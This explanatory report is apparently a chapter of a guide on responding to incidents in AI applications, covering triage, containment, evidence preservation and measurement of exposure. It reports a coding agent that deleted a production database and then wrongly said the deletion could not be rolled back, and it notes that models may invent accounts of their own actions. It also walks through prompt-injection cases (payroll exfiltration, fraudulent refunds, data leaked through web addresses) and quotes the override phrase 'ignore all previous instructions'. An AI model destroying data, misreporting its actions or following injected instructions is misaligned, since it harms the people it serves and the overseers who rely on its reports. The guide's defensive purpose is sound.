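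A second logging gap opened almost immediately. *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (Knowles, 2026) reports that, in late August 2025, Microsoft's tool for building custom agents did not log four kinds of administrative change, including removing an agent's sign-in requirement and switching off its conversation log. Someone with editing rights could have made both changes, published the agent and extracted its data anonymously, leaving no record of the changes or the conversation. Microsoft fixed the logging of all four by October, but in November the logs for two were again missing or unreliable. In March 2026, Microsoft's engineers said they could not reproduce the problem.

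Knowles found the gap by making each change herself, waiting 24 hours for the log to update and comparing the result with Microsoft's documentation. Any deployer can test its own application the same way. The regression in November is a reason to repeat the test regularly.

### Attack, malfunction or ordinary error

Triage begins when an alert or complaint arrives. The team decides whether there is an incident, what kind it is and how urgently to act. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) divides incidents into attacks on the AI, misuse of the AI or its data, and failures of the AI. When an application does something strange, it also helps to distinguish a malfunction from the errors that language models make even when everything is working.

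Suppose the mail assistant has sent an invoice to the wrong person. If a retrieved message contained an instruction to send it to that person, this is an attack. If several employees have had the same problem since this morning's software update, a malfunction is more likely. If the employee asked the assistant to send the invoice to Anna, and it picked the wrong Anna from the address book, this is an ordinary error, though it may still be a data breach. To tell these cases apart, the analyst needs the retrieved text, the version history and the original request.

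OWASP groups signs of AI compromise and of ordinary intrusion by the system layer where they appear. The table gives examples from its lists, each with a harmless explanation to rule out.

| Layer | Sign of an attack on the AI | Sign of ordinary intrusion | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Accuracy suddenly drops | Someone gains unauthorised access to the model's weights | The provider released a new version |
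| Implementation (code and pipelines) | The AI code changes unexpectedly | An intruder uses a key to the deployment servers | A developer did not announce a change |
| System (storage, computing, network) | Processors are busy with no job scheduled | Cryptocurrency miners run on the AI servers | Someone started a test by hand |
| Runtime (live inputs and outputs) | Answers contain confidential data | Unauthorised code runs beside the model | The user was entitled to the data |

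The lists are most useful for deciding where to look and whom to call, and less useful for identifying the cause. A model file with an unexpected hash appears under both headings, and a malfunction can also cause a sudden loss of accuracy. A deployer that rents its model will find most of its evidence in the runtime layer, because it cannot inspect the model and may not hear about every change to it.

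### Why a flag or a spike is only a signal

Many detectors look for suspicious wording. OWASP suggests searching prompts for phrases such as "ignore all previous instructions", comparing them with known attacks and asking another model to judge their intent. Other detectors look at behaviour, such as a user who keeps rewording a request that a filter has blocked. One of OWASP's sample rules suspends an API key and alerts the person on call after more than 50 failed content checks from one network address in ten minutes.

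TechInformed reports that Microsoft's playbook treats a positive jailbreak flag as a potential signal, not a confirmed attack. An employee who tells the assistant to ignore the previous instructions and use only the attached file may trigger the flag while doing ordinary work, and even a real attempt may have failed. A negative result does not prove safety either, since EchoLeak got past Microsoft's classifier. The jailbreak flag applies to what the user typed. Copilot's log has a separate flag for indirect injections, which arrive in a document or email. The number of false alarms a detector produces depends partly on how rare attacks are, which matters when a team decides whether to block flagged input.

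Heavy use is just as ambiguous. The playbook treats more than 50 Copilot events from one user in an hour as an outlier worth checking, but notes that enthusiastic users, automated workflows and testing can produce the same volume. An attacker who needs only one successful email will not cause such a spike.

Signals are more convincing in combination, especially when one of them is an action. For Azure, the playbook looks for cases where a model's response exposed a credential and someone listed access keys within an hour. The exposed credential needs replacing even if no one listed keys. Actions are also useful signals because an attacker can reword an instruction endlessly but still has to get the data out. A first message to an unknown address is suspicious however the request was phrased.

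### How severe is it?

The same injection can be trivial in one application and serious in another. A public chatbot that can read only published manuals may give one user a silly answer if it follows a malicious instruction. An assistant with access to customer records can expose them, and if it can also send mail, it can do so without anyone noticing. Severity depends on what data the application can reach, what it is allowed to do and who would be affected, and hardly at all on how clever the prompt is.

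OWASP has the team rate an incident from 1 to 4 on each of five dimensions, such as the effect on data and the effect on the system's function, and use the highest rating as the overall severity. In OWASP's example, the data score is 4, the functional score is 2 and the others are 1 or 2, so the incident is critical. Averaging the scores would have given between 1.8 and 2.4 and hidden the severe effect on data. The drawback of using the highest rating is that an incident with one score of 4 ranks the same as an incident with five.

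Microsoft's readiness guidance adds that teams should judge severity by the setting, the people affected and the nature of the content, as well as the number of records, because inaccurate medical advice is more dangerous than inaccurate trivia. A leak of ten patients' files could well deserve a faster response than one of ten thousand product descriptions.

The severity rating determines how fast the team must act. OWASP's example for a critical incident allows less than 15 minutes to begin containment, while Microsoft asks for at least one containment measure that the team can carry out within 60 minutes of declaring an incident. Neither explains how it chose its figure. Both deadlines are too short for a full investigation, so the first rating has to assume a plausible bad outcome. The team can lower it once it has established from the logs how much was exposed.

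### From an alert to a decision

Suppose that at 14:10 the company running the mail assistant gets an alert about an accounts clerk. One of her prompts has set off the jailbreak flag, and she has used the assistant 64 times in the past hour.

The analyst on duty calls the user and learns that she has been pasting the same template for every invoice because it is the end of the month, sometimes telling the assistant to ignore the previous one. That explains the flag and the volume, and many analysts would close the alert at this point.

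A check of what the assistant accessed shows that it read only messages from suppliers in 63 of the 64 requests. In the other request, at 13:52, it also opened a payroll file marked confidential and wrote a note to its memory. The clerk says she asked only about an invoice. The detector for injected instructions found nothing, and the assistant has not sent any mail since. The search function may have returned the wrong file because the payroll file and the invoice both contained the words "June total", or a supplier's message may have contained an instruction to fetch the payroll file.

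The analyst cannot settle this from the metadata, and approval to read the full text will take an hour. Meanwhile the assistant can still send mail, and its next message might include salaries. She declares a suspected incident and rates it as if the payroll file had leaked, because that would affect every employee. She has the assistant's sending and memory switched off for this clerk's account, keeps a copy of the note and stops the deletion of the session's logs. The clerk will have to answer suppliers herself for the afternoon, which is a minor inconvenience if the alert turns out to be false.

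At 15:20, the analyst reads the text and finds that a supplier's message from that morning contains an instruction to find salary figures and add them to the next reply. The assistant has copied the figures into its memory but has not yet written that reply. She confirms the attack and starts searching other mailboxes for the same message. If she had found only a bad search result, she would have lowered the rating and recorded a malfunction. Someone would still have had to find out why an accounts clerk's assistant could open the payroll file.

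## How can a manipulated system be contained without causing more damage?

The analyst in the payroll example switched off sending and memory for only one clerk's account. She could have taken the smaller step of blocking the supplier's address, or the larger one of shutting the assistant down for the whole company. These options stop different parts of an attack, and the drastic ones can do more damage than the attack itself.

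### Eight containment actions

The table shows how each action applies to an application like the mail assistant. The fourth column lists evidence the action could destroy, especially if done carelessly.

| Action | What it stops | What it leaves running | Evidence at risk | Cost to the business |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block an input source | New content from that sender or site | Text the application has already stored; the same text from elsewhere | The messages, if the server rejects them instead of setting them aside | Genuine messages arrive late |
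| Disable tools | New actions through those tools | Reading, answering, memory writes, calls already sent | Little | Staff do the work by hand |
| Revoke credentials | Use of the key, including by someone who copied it | Other keys, and sometimes tokens already issued | Account records, if someone deletes the account instead of disabling it | Everything else that uses the key fails |
| Stop outbound traffic | Data leaving, and downloads of attack code | Internal actions, such as deleting files | Signs of where data was going, unless the firewall logs blocked attempts | Outside services fail, including a rented model |
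| Freeze memory | New notes and, if reading is off too, the use of old ones | The current session and its tools | None, unless someone resets the memory | Users have to repeat themselves |
| Quarantine a document collection | Retrieval from it | Copies in sessions, memory and other indexes | The original index, if someone rebuilds it | Answers get worse, also in other applications that share it |
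| Switch to a restricted mode | Actions without a person's approval | The model still reads the malicious text and can mislead the reviewer | Little | Work slows down |
| Shut down | All new model activity | Issued tokens, queued tasks, stored instructions | Temporary files and the contents of working memory | The service stops, with some jobs half done |

Blocking a source is quick, but an attacker can send the same text from another address. Microsoft therefore recommends block lists only as a stopgap.

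Restrictions on tools belong in the software around the model, not in the system prompt, where an injection could override them. If the mail server rejects the assistant's token, the assistant cannot send mail, whatever the model writes.

Responders conventionally often contain an attack by cutting a machine off from part of the network. That does little against a hijacked assistant that causes harm through a mail server it needs for its normal work. In NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists* (2026), the programme of the May workshop, Kyriakos Lambros of the security company Zenity argues that containment for agents has to act on the agent's authority instead of on network segments.

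Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, reaches a similar conclusion for attacks that hide dormant instructions in many agents. The recommended first steps are to revoke the agents' credentials, block outbound traffic, turn off automatic forwarding and synchronisation, and make shared storage read-only. Responders can do all this before they know where the malicious instruction is or what triggers it. The argument is theoretical but draws on experiments. In one, a sandbox stopped the complete chain of infection between agents, although none of the 82 public configurations that could be analysed had it switched on.

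In CoSAI's playbook for prompt injection, the containment action depends on how the injection reached the agent. If the user typed it, the team suspends the session. If it is in the agent's configuration, the team takes the agent offline. If it came from retrieved content, the team only filters or rechecks the documents. That is too weak if the agent has already acted on the text, because its tools and memory are still available. CoSAI's separate advice to disable an agent's tools fits that case better.

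### What survives the end of a session

Closing a chat or stopping a process ends the model's current work. It does not undo anything that other systems have already accepted.

Okta, an identity management company, describes a manual "kill switch" in which an administrator disables the agent's record, the linked application and the server that authorises it. The agent can then obtain no new tokens, but existing ones work until they expire unless the administrator revokes them separately. If tokens last an hour, someone who has copied one may be able to use it for most of that hour.

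Several agents may also depend on one secret. In Microsoft's Entra ID, an organisation can create agents from a shared template called a blueprint. Datadog Security Labs found that anyone with a blueprint's secret can sign in as the blueprint and as every agent identity associated with it. If an attacker has that secret, disabling one agent leaves the others open, so responders may have to act on the blueprint as well. Datadog Security Labs gives steps for disabling and deleting both.

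Stopping an agent does not cancel the tasks it has already queued. If it has sent a payment request or scheduled a message, another program will still carry it out. Logan Kelly, writing for the software vendor Waxell, adds that the agent may have started other agents, which have their own sessions and tokens. Responders have to find each queued task and each additional agent and stop it in the system that holds it.

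Stored instructions, such as the false note about invoices, can restart an attack once the assistant has a new token. Matsuoka describes the Mini Shai-Hulud attack of May 2026, in which malicious npm packages added a command to the settings of coding agents. Clearing the chat history would not have removed the command, which ran at the start of each session and collected credentials again.

Replacing the model has the same weakness, because the new model reads the old memory, documents and settings, and calls the same tools. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists deleting unsafe memories and quarantining poisoned documents as separate steps from rolling back the model. A different model may follow the malicious text less often, which is useful, but replacing the model does not remove that text.

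### Stopping one agent and not its neighbours

According to MuleSoft, the only way to stop an agent on many platforms is to take down the software environment it runs in, along with every healthy agent there. MuleSoft has an interest in this claim because it sells a switch for stopping a single agent. *AI-IRS* (Nimura, 2026), a presentation for Japan's AI Safety Institute, recommends stopping only the affected components and having people take over their work. This requires monitoring that shows which components are affected.

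Separate identities make it possible to cut off a single agent. Microsoft advises giving every agent its own identity instead of an employee's, naming a person responsible for each agent, and measuring how long it takes to cut off a compromised one.

*Optional Traps* (2026) tested automatic revocation with a decoy credential. Each agent had its own signed identity, and the server cut an agent off as soon as it used the decoy. Three agents used it, 39, 54 and 59 seconds after the server offered it. The server refused all 58 of their later requests, while other agents kept their access. However, one of the agents it cut off was legitimate. It had the correct key in its prompt but used the decoy instead. Automatic revocation is therefore risky for an agent whose work cannot wait, unless someone can quickly restore its access. The test was small, and in another run the attacking agents were so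 slow that they ran out of time before the defence mattered.

### Contain first or copy first?

Microsoft advises teams to stop the harm first and investigate in parallel, but CoSAI's steps for preserving evidence include "forensic copies before containment". If a team follows CoSAI literally, the attack continues while the team makes the copies.

If the hijacked mail assistant is sending four messages a minute and copying its whole document collection takes 45 minutes, copying first would let it send another 180 messages. Microsoft's order is clearly right here, especially since blocking the assistant's mail destroys no evidence.

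CoSAI's order is right when the assistant is idle and the team has found a false note that has been in its memory for three weeks. Resetting the memory a few minutes sooner would prevent no harm, but it could destroy the only record of what the note said and which session wrote it.

Containment therefore conflicts with preserving evidence only when it erases something, such as by resetting memory, rebuilding an index or killing a process. For applications with memory, CoSAI's list of containment measures includes resetting the memory and purging the conversation history. A team that took these steps without first saving a copy would lose the text it needs to find the attack's entry point. CoSAI also tells teams to avoid destroying evidence during containment.

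*SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, combines containment with recording the system's state in one step: revoking credentials, blocking outbound traffic, freezing queues and taking snapshots of the sandboxes the agent runs in. A snapshot records the state of a disk or database at one moment. Many storage systems can take one in seconds because they mark the current data as fixed and save later changes separately. Responders can then make a full copy from the snapshot.

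In most cases, the team can start with actions that erase nothing, then take snapshots before doing anything destructive. It can suspend a process instead of killing it, which preserves its working memory. Pausing the application before taking the snapshots also keeps them consistent with each other. Otherwise, the memory snapshot might include a refund that is not yet in the queue snapshot.

Matsuoka's list of what to preserve includes the conversation, startup prompts, plugins, tool definitions, memory, retrieval indexes and the files that control what runs when a session starts. A deployer that rents its model cannot copy it, but can record the exact version. The snapshot may also contain working credentials and customer data, so it needs stricter access controls than ordinary logs.

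If harm is continuing and only a destructive action would stop it, the team should take that action and accept the loss of evidence. Preparing a quick export in advance makes this situation much rarer.

### When the response does more damage than the attack

Saul warns that AWS customers often improvise containment during an incident and do more damage than the attacker. Killing an agent can corrupt the data of systems that depend on it. Rolling back a model can break services built for the newer version, and isolating a document index can take down the live service. In his view, this happens because nobody worked out in advance which business functions each component supports.

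His slides describe no particular incident and give no losses, so it is hard to say how common this is, but the mechanism is plausible. An agent that changes orders might cancel the old order and then create the new one. If someone stops the agent between those steps, the customer has no order, and nobody may notice until the delivery fails to arrive.

Saul recommends writing a decision tree for each component before an incident. The tree lists what the component does for the business, how the team could contain it, what harm each option would do, and who has the authority to accept that harm. He wants security staff, machine learning engineers and business owners to check the tree together. He also wants it to include the harm from doing nothing, to guard against the opposite mistake of leaving an attack running because every option looks too harmful.

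CoSAI assigns containment authority by role. In its example, the incident commander is accountable for taking a model offline, an engineer does the work, the legal team is consulted and the communications team is informed. Saul would base authority on the size of the business impact, which is better for small, reversible actions because the analyst on duty could pause one tool without waiting for anyone. CoSAI's approach is a reasonable default for a shutdown, as long as the team doesn't wait for an absent lawyer. Under either approach, each person needs a deputy in case an attack happens at night.

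### Argus: ending one command and letting the agent continue

*Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026) describes an even narrower form of containment called Argus, which ends only the command that breaks the rules and lets the agent carry on with its task. Argus is meant for agents that run commands on a Linux computer. It works in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which every program has to go through to open a file or make a connection.

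1. Argus reads the user's task from the agent's traffic to the model. It accepts only text that matches what the user actually entered, so an instruction in a web page cannot pass as the task.
2. It lists the files and sites the task names and what the user asked to do with each. A request to summarise a report gives permission to read it, for example, but not to delete it.
3. It lets routine work proceed, such as editing files in the project folder. It holds riskier operations before they take effect, including sending data and changing files elsewhere.
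4. It compares each held operation with the task and with the deployer's list of trusted sites and folders. If that does not settle the matter, a second language model judges whether the operation fits the task. Argus blocks the operation unless that model approves it with a confidence of at least 0.7.
5. To block an operation, Argus ends the process responsible and any processes it started. The agent sees that its command failed and can try another approach. After ten such interventions, Argus ends the whole session.

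In the researchers' example, a user asks an agent to fix a failing test, and a file in the project tells the agent to upload a cloud credential. Argus ends the upload command, and the agent goes back to the test. Argus also tracks which processes have handled sensitive data, so an attacker cannot get around it just by reading the credential in one command and sending it in another.

Kashyap and colleagues tested this with ORBIT, a benchmark they built with 126 attacks and 43 ordinary tasks. The agents ran real commands, and each successful attack left a trace, such as a particular file. The researchers checked for that trace instead of relying on Argus's alerts. They ran every scenario five times and counted an attack as successful if it worked even once.

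The table adds up the results for each attack type to give totals for all 126 attacks. Some of the paper's averages leave out the attacks on Argus itself, so it reports an average drop of 28.6 percentage points, while the full set gives about 34.

| Model | Successful attacks without Argus | With Argus | Ordinary tasks with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 123 (98%) | 49 (39%) | 0 of 43 |
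| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77 (61%) | 35 (28%) | 2 of 43 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 (19%) | 0 | 0 of 43 |
| GLM-5.2 | 78 (62%) | 47 (37%) | 12 of 43 |

Argus did best when the attack required unusual behaviour. With GPT-5.1, it stopped all 15 attempts to run the attacker's commands but only 3 of 15 attempts to extract data using search results, because searching and sending requests are also part of normal work. No attempt to switch Argus off succeeded, but some of those attacks still achieved their other aim (4 of 15 with Sonnet 4.6 and 6 of 15 with GLM-5.2).

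Argus reduced the share of tasks the agents completed by 0.7 percentage points on average. On GPT-5.1, it stopped 61% of the attacks, and the agent completed 98% of its tasks. CaMeL, an earlier defence that restricts an agent's plan in advance, stopped 55% of the attacks, and the agent completed 77% of its tasks. Kashyap and colleagues did not compare Argus with a version that ends the whole session at the first violation, so the tests don't show how much work the narrower containment saves.

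*AIR* (2026) instead builds containment and recovery into the agent's working loop. The paper acknowledges that this depends on well-designed rules and on the quality of the agent's reasoning. That is a drawback when an attacker has manipulated the reasoning. Argus runs outside the agent, under a separate user account that the agent cannot control.

Argus is a useful extra layer for coding agents, but it cannot replace an emergency stop because more than a third of attacks still succeed on two of the four models. It follows only one agent's processes, so it cannot connect the steps of an attack spread over several independent agents. It also offers no guarantee against attacks that use only permitted operations, which could include a fraudulent refund through the company's usual payment service. The payment service would have to limit such refunds itself.

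### A decision sequence for a refund agent

Consider an online shop whose agent reads customers' mail, looks up orders, replies and issues refunds of up to €200. The payment service puts refunds in a queue and pays them out every 15 minutes. The shop has agreed in advance who may do what:

| Action | Expected cost | Who may order it |
|---|---|---|
| Pause the agent's refunds and hold its queue | Customers wait up to a day | Analyst on duty |
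| Turn its replies into drafts | Two employees check them | Analyst on duty |
| Switch off its memory | Customers repeat some details | Analyst on duty |
| Revoke its payment credential | Refunds through the website stop too, because it uses the same credential | Head of payments or deputy |
| Shut the agent down | Staff answer 400 messages a day | Head of customer service or, after ten minutes without an answer, the incident commander |

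At 09:21, an alert shows that the agent has requested 14 refunds of €180 each to the same bank account, for orders from 14 different customers. The service paid five of them at 09:15 and is due to pay the other nine at 09:30.

The analyst starts with the payment service because money is about to go out. By 09:23 she has paused the agent's refunds and held the nine payments in the queue, which total €1,620. Closing the agent's session would not have stopped those payments.

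The agent could still send customers' details to the attacker, so she holds its replies as drafts and switches off its memory, which erases nothing. At 09:26 she runs a prepared export of the session, memory, queue and settings, which takes 40 seconds. She can copy the mailbox later because the mail server keeps the original messages.

Next she considers the payment credential. The program adds it only after the model has written a tool call, so the model never had it. The payment service's log also shows requests only from the shop's own server. Revoking the credential would stop refunds on the website for little benefit. If the log had shown an unfamiliar address, she would have called the head of payments. Once the credential was revoked, someone would have tested it to confirm that it no longer worked. Cline missed this step with its npm token.

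By 09:40 she has found the instruction in a customer's message and three copies from other addresses. Blocking these four addresses won't stop messages from a fifth, so the agent stays in draft mode. The employees checking the drafts know to call the head of customer service if a draft contains another customer's data, because a shutdown may then be justified.

Finally, the analyst tests the pause by requesting a €1 refund through the agent's account. The payment service rejects it.

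## How is the damage measured?

By 09:40, the online shop's analyst knew that the refund agent had cost the shop €900, which the payment service had paid out in five refunds of €180. She did not know whose orders the agent had looked up, or whether it had included any customer's details in a reply to the attacker. It could have read every order in the shop, but so far she could link it to only 14. The number of orders it read lies somewhere between those two figures, and measuring the damage mostly means narrowing that range.

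### Potential and confirmed exposure

Potential exposure is everything the manipulated system could have read or changed while an attacker could influence it. Confirmed exposure is the part it did read, change or send out, according to the evidence. Responders work out both from the compromise window, the system's permissions, the affected sessions and the outbound traffic.

The compromise window starts when the malicious content could first have influenced the application and ends when a test shows that containment works. Starting the window at the first alert would leave out every session before someone noticed the attack. If the true start is unknown, the team can use the earliest plausible date, such as the day a vulnerable feature went live, and move it later if the evidence supports it.

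The data each session could reach depends on the assistant's permissions. The team needs the permissions that applied during the incident, because an administrator may have tightened them since. The reachable data varies by employee if the assistant uses each employee's own access, but is the same for everyone if it uses a shared service account.

A session is affected if the model read the malicious content or something derived from it, such as a note in memory. Investigators then check outbound traffic to find out which of the data the application read also left the company. If a session read 50 records and contacted nobody outside, at most the employee using it saw them.

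Let R(s) be the set of records that session s could reach, and L(s) the set that its log shows it read. Then:

- The potential exposure is the union of R(s) over all sessions in the window.
- The confirmed exposure is the union of L(s) over the sessions whose logs show that they were affected.
- The upper estimate is the confirmed exposure plus R(s) for every session without logs.

These are unions, so a record that appears in three sessions counts once. Missing logs can raise the upper estimate in the last line, because the team cannot rule out that an unlogged session read everything it could reach. If the logs are complete, the upper estimate equals the confirmed exposure, and if there are no logs, it equals the potential exposure. The same method works for data sent out, with L(s) as the set of records that left.

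### An invented example

The company and all the numbers in this example are invented. A company that sells alarm systems has 120,000 customer records, divided equally among four regional support teams. Its support assistant answers employees' questions from a shared document collection. It can look up customers with the permissions of the employee who is asking, and it can open web pages. It has no memory.

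On Monday at 09:00, an attacker plants a troubleshooting guide in the collection. The guide contains hidden instructions for the assistant to look up customers and open a page on the attacker's site, with the customers' records written into the web address. On Wednesday, the logging server is down for three hours. The company removes the guide on Friday at 17:00 and checks that searches no longer return it.

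| Sessions between Monday and Friday | Number |
|---|---|
| Logged, did not read the guide | 1,900 |
| Logged, read the guide, no outbound request | 45 |
| Logged, read the guide, contacted the attacker's site | 15 |
| No logs | 40 |
| Total | 2,000 |

All four teams used the assistant that week, so the potential exposure is 120,000 records. The assistant read the guide in 60 sessions, all of them from the northern team. The logs from those sessions show that it read 900 different records and sent 220 of them to the attacker.

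The 40 sessions without logs make up 2% of all sessions but account for nearly all the uncertainty. Of these, 25 belonged to the northern team and 15 to the eastern team. Each team can see 30,000 customers, so the upper estimate is 60,000 records, both for data read and for data sent. If the logging server had stayed up and those sessions had turned out to be harmless, the company could have named all the affected customers, 220 in total.

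Logs from another system can lower the estimate of the maximum number of customer records sent. The company's firewall kept working during Wednesday's outage and recorded 17 requests to the attacker's site over the week. Fifteen match logged sessions, and the other two occurred during the outage. Encryption hides the contents of those two, but the assistant cannot open an address longer than 2,000 characters, and a customer record takes up at least 100 characters. The two requests could therefore have carried at most 40 records between them, which puts the maximum total at 260.

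The company still doesn't know whose records those 40 were, and they could belong to any of the 60,000 customers. The limit of 40 also assumes that the attacker did not compress the records, take only fragments such as phone numbers, or send anything to a second site. The team should check the firewall for traffic to other unfamiliar destinations during the outage.

Fifteen of the 1,960 logged sessions contacted the attacker's site. At that rate, the expected number among the 40 unlogged sessions is about 0.3. This estimate can help in deciding what to investigate first, but it assumes that the logs went missing at random. That would be false if the attacker had switched off the logging, because they would have chosen which hours went unlogged.

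### Four kinds of damage

The alarm company has so far counted only the data that was disclosed. An attack can also alter data, cause actions outside the application or mislead people, and each leaves different evidence.

Altered data is often easier to measure than disclosed data because the alteration is still there. The team can compare the current records with a backup from before the compromise window, much as Cline compared its published packages with their source code. It then has to exclude the changes employees made during normal work. The comparison does not require the assistant's logs, but it misses anything the attacker changed and then changed back.

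The best evidence of an agent's actions is usually in the system that carried them out. A payment service records its refunds whether or not the agent logged them, and a mail server records sent messages. The team should count attempted, completed and reversed actions separately. The shop's agent requested 14 refunds worth €2,520, but the loss was €900 because the analyst stopped nine in the queue.

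Missing logs affect estimates of disclosure the most, because reading a record usually changes nothing in it. A company without session logs may know exactly how many refunds its agent paid but not how many customer files the agent opened.

### Tracing the people who were misled

People misled by manipulated answers are the hardest to count, because the damage depends on what they did after reading. Suppose the planted guide also contained a false support number, answered by the attacker. The alarm company could trace it as follows:

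1. It lists the sessions in which the model read the guide. There are 60.
2. It searches the answers from those sessions for the number, including versions with different spacing. It finds 48. Someone reads the other 12 in case the guide changed them in a different way.
3. It searches outgoing mail, tickets and internal documents for the number. Employees sent it to 31 customers, and one pasted it into a public help page that had 400 visits before the company corrected it.
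4. It asks employees whether they gave the number out by phone, since a call may leave no written record.
5. It contacts the 31 customers and puts a warning on the help page. Six people say they called the number.

The result is 31 known recipients, up to 400 other readers and six people who say they acted on the false information. These figures should stay separate, because adding them up would count some people twice and treat someone who glanced at a web page the same as someone who gave a stranger their alarm code. The third step also covers the 40 sessions without logs, as long as the employees passed the number on in writing.

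A phone number is easy to search for. If the guide had instead left out a safety warning, the company would have no distinctive text to look for. To see which kinds of question the guide affected, it could ask the assistant the same questions with and without the guide, several times each because the answers vary, and compare the results. The company would still have to ask employees what they then told customers.

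### AWS's seven elements

A team that starts from one alert can easily measure one kind of damage and overlook another. To help prevent this, AWS's *Methodology for incident response on generative AI workloads* lists seven elements to examine. It applies them to a hypothetical incident in which an intruder found a company's cloud credentials in a public code repository.

| Element | What to establish | In the AWS example |
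|---|---|---|
| Access | Does the company still control its account, and can the attacker still get in? | The intruder has full access to all resources |
| Infrastructure changes | Did anyone access or change the servers, databases or websites around the application? | Investigators look for new or deleted servers and databases |
| AI changes | Did anyone change the models, system prompts, code, filters or logging? | The intruder removes the filters and requests access to more models |
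| Data store changes | Did anyone change the document collections, training data, agents or plugins? | The intruder uploads false data to the document collection |
| Invocation | What went into the model, and what came out? | Unknown, because nobody had turned on the log |
| Private data | Which confidential data could the application reach, and did anyone read or alter it? | The guide only gives advice, such as keeping this data in a separate account |
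| Agency | What could the application do on its own, and what did it do? | It has full access to an email service, so the intruder could send spam |

The elements provide most of the information needed to calculate exposure. At the alarm company, the data store changes would show when the guide arrived, which is the start of the exposure window. The private data and agency elements show what the application could reach, and the invocation element shows which sessions were affected.

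Invocation is also the element most likely to lack records. AWS warns that Amazon Bedrock, its service for running models, does not log prompts and responses by default. The standard activity log shows only that someone called the model. Investigators in the example therefore could not tell whether the intruder got the model to reveal anything from the document collection, and would have to assume that everything in it was exposed. They should also look for a command that deletes the logging settings. If the intruder switched the log off, the time of that command marks where the record stops.

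Actions under the agency element can be hard to trace to a user. When the application calls another service, such as email, that service's log gives the AI service as the source of the request. To identify the user, investigators have to match the suspicious message with the log of model calls, for example by time.

The order of the elements suits a stolen credential better than a prompt injection. Someone who emails instructions to an assistant never enters the company's cloud account, and AWS notes that its threat detection service may miss an attacker who only uses a public-facing application. Checks of the first two elements can therefore find nothing wrong while customer data is leaving. For a suspected injection, it makes sense to check invocation, private data and agency before the other four.

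None of the seven elements covers the people who received manipulated answers. Responders can use the invocation log to discover that a model produced misinformation, but identifying who read it is a separate task.

### Microsoft's scope, context and signal

The AWS list covers what to examine, and Microsoft's Copilot playbook gives an order: scope (users, times and services), then context (what they accessed), then signal (the alerts).

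At the alarm company, the scope step produces the list of 2,000 sessions and reveals the gap on Wednesday.

Investigators also ask whether the access fits the users' normal work. TechInformed reports that investigators following Microsoft's playbook measure Copilot's "blast radius" by the files, emails and calendar items it referred to, and check unusual access against the company's data classification. This way, the alarm company would find the 60 sessions that read the guide and the 900 customer records they opened.

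Investigators consider the signal last, even if an alert started the investigation. An injection alert is strong evidence on one of the 15 sessions that contacted the attacker's site, but on a session that never retrieved the guide it may be a false alarm or a different attack. The outcome can be normal use, a policy violation or signs of compromise.

Determining the scope of an attack first takes longer than opening the flagged session, but a team that looks only at flagged sessions will miss any damage in sessions its detectors didn't flag.

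The "blast radius" based on referenced files counts only confirmed exposure, so it is a minimum. It misses any file that the log failed to record, as happened with Copilot until August 2025. For agents, Microsoft's approach comes closer to covering both confirmed and potential exposure, because investigators also establish what data each agent was authorised to access and whether it used that authorisation as expected.

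Some agents make even the scope step difficult. TechInformed adds that the playbook includes a search for agents that people can use without signing in. Investigators may reconstruct everything such an agent did and still not know who was using it. The playbook also includes a search for agents connected to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking models to other software. The agent could have read data or taken action in any of those tools, and each has its own logs to collect.

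### The application's own account

Asking the assistant what it did is quick and can produce a useful lead, but its answer is not proof. A language model does not keep a separate record of its actions. It generates an answer from the text in its input, which may no longer include the relevant tool calls, and it can fill the gaps with something plausible. The input may also still contain the malicious instructions, which could include an instruction to deny that anything happened.

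An AI agent's own account of the damage can be wrong even when no attacker is involved. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that a coding agent from Replit had deleted his production database and told him that the deletion could not be rolled back. He tried the rollback anyway, and it worked. If he had believed the agent, he would have recorded the data as permanently lost.

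A model may equally report actions it never took. If an investigator asks "Did you send the payroll file to anyone?", the reply may be an apology and a detailed account of something that never happened. Open questions are safer, and it is best to ask them in a copy of the session with its tools switched off, so that the questioning does not cause new actions or change the evidence.

If an answer from the alarm company's assistant includes a web address, the team can search the firewall log for it. The team should also check that log if the answer is that nothing was sent, and leave the estimate unchanged until then. When the surrounding program carries out a tool call, the log entry it writes is much better evidence than the model's description of the call, and the receiving system's record is better still.

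### The Binance theft

Investigators can measure a loss within days and still be unable to say how much of it to blame on an AI tool, as in the theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on 29 October 2026. In its initial report, Binance (2026) put the affected assets at about $6.34 billion and listed "compromised internal AI tooling" among the attackers' techniques.

According to *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026), the attack began months earlier, in June, when an engineer on the wallet team downloaded a malicious version of a developer tool. Binance noticed, replaced his computer and changed his credentials, but the attackers had learned what work he and his colleagues did. In September, they invited a second engineer to a fake job interview and got him to install malware on his work computer.

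On 20 October, the attackers used the second engineer's computer to access an internal AI tool, and through that tool they compromised the computers of two more employees. One was the wallet engineer from June, whose new computer held a token for deploying software. Nine days later, the attackers logged on to the other employee's computer, used the stolen token to deploy their own program and started the theft.

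The amount stolen was easy to establish because blockchain transfers are public. Two days after the theft, EconoTimes' *Binance Probes Wider Breach After Estimated $6.3 Billion Theft* (2026) reported that the analysis company TRM Labs had traced $6.36 billion across ten blockchains. Binance later gave a figure within 0.3% of that, and the difference could come from converting tokens to dollars at slightly different prices. About $2.85 billion has been frozen or intercepted, leaving roughly $3.5 billion that has not been. Binance is covering the loss, so its customers should not bear it.

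Binance's explanation of the attack changed more than the amount did. Early on 30 October, its *Security Incident Update* suggested that the attack might involve one engineer's laptop. Four days later, the company described a campaign that had compromised three employees' computers and an AI tool.

The theft also shows why a compromise window should end only when a test confirms that the attackers' access no longer works. Binance suspended withdrawals after detecting the attack, but the attackers had already authorised their own program to move funds from one of Binance's Ethereum wallets, and that authorisation didn't depend on the withdrawal system. The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026) reported that the last transfer came nearly four hours after the first. According to Binance, it cleared the authorisation at 00:10 UTC on 30 October.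 An estimate that stopped at the suspension would have missed the funds taken between then and the clearing of the authorisation.

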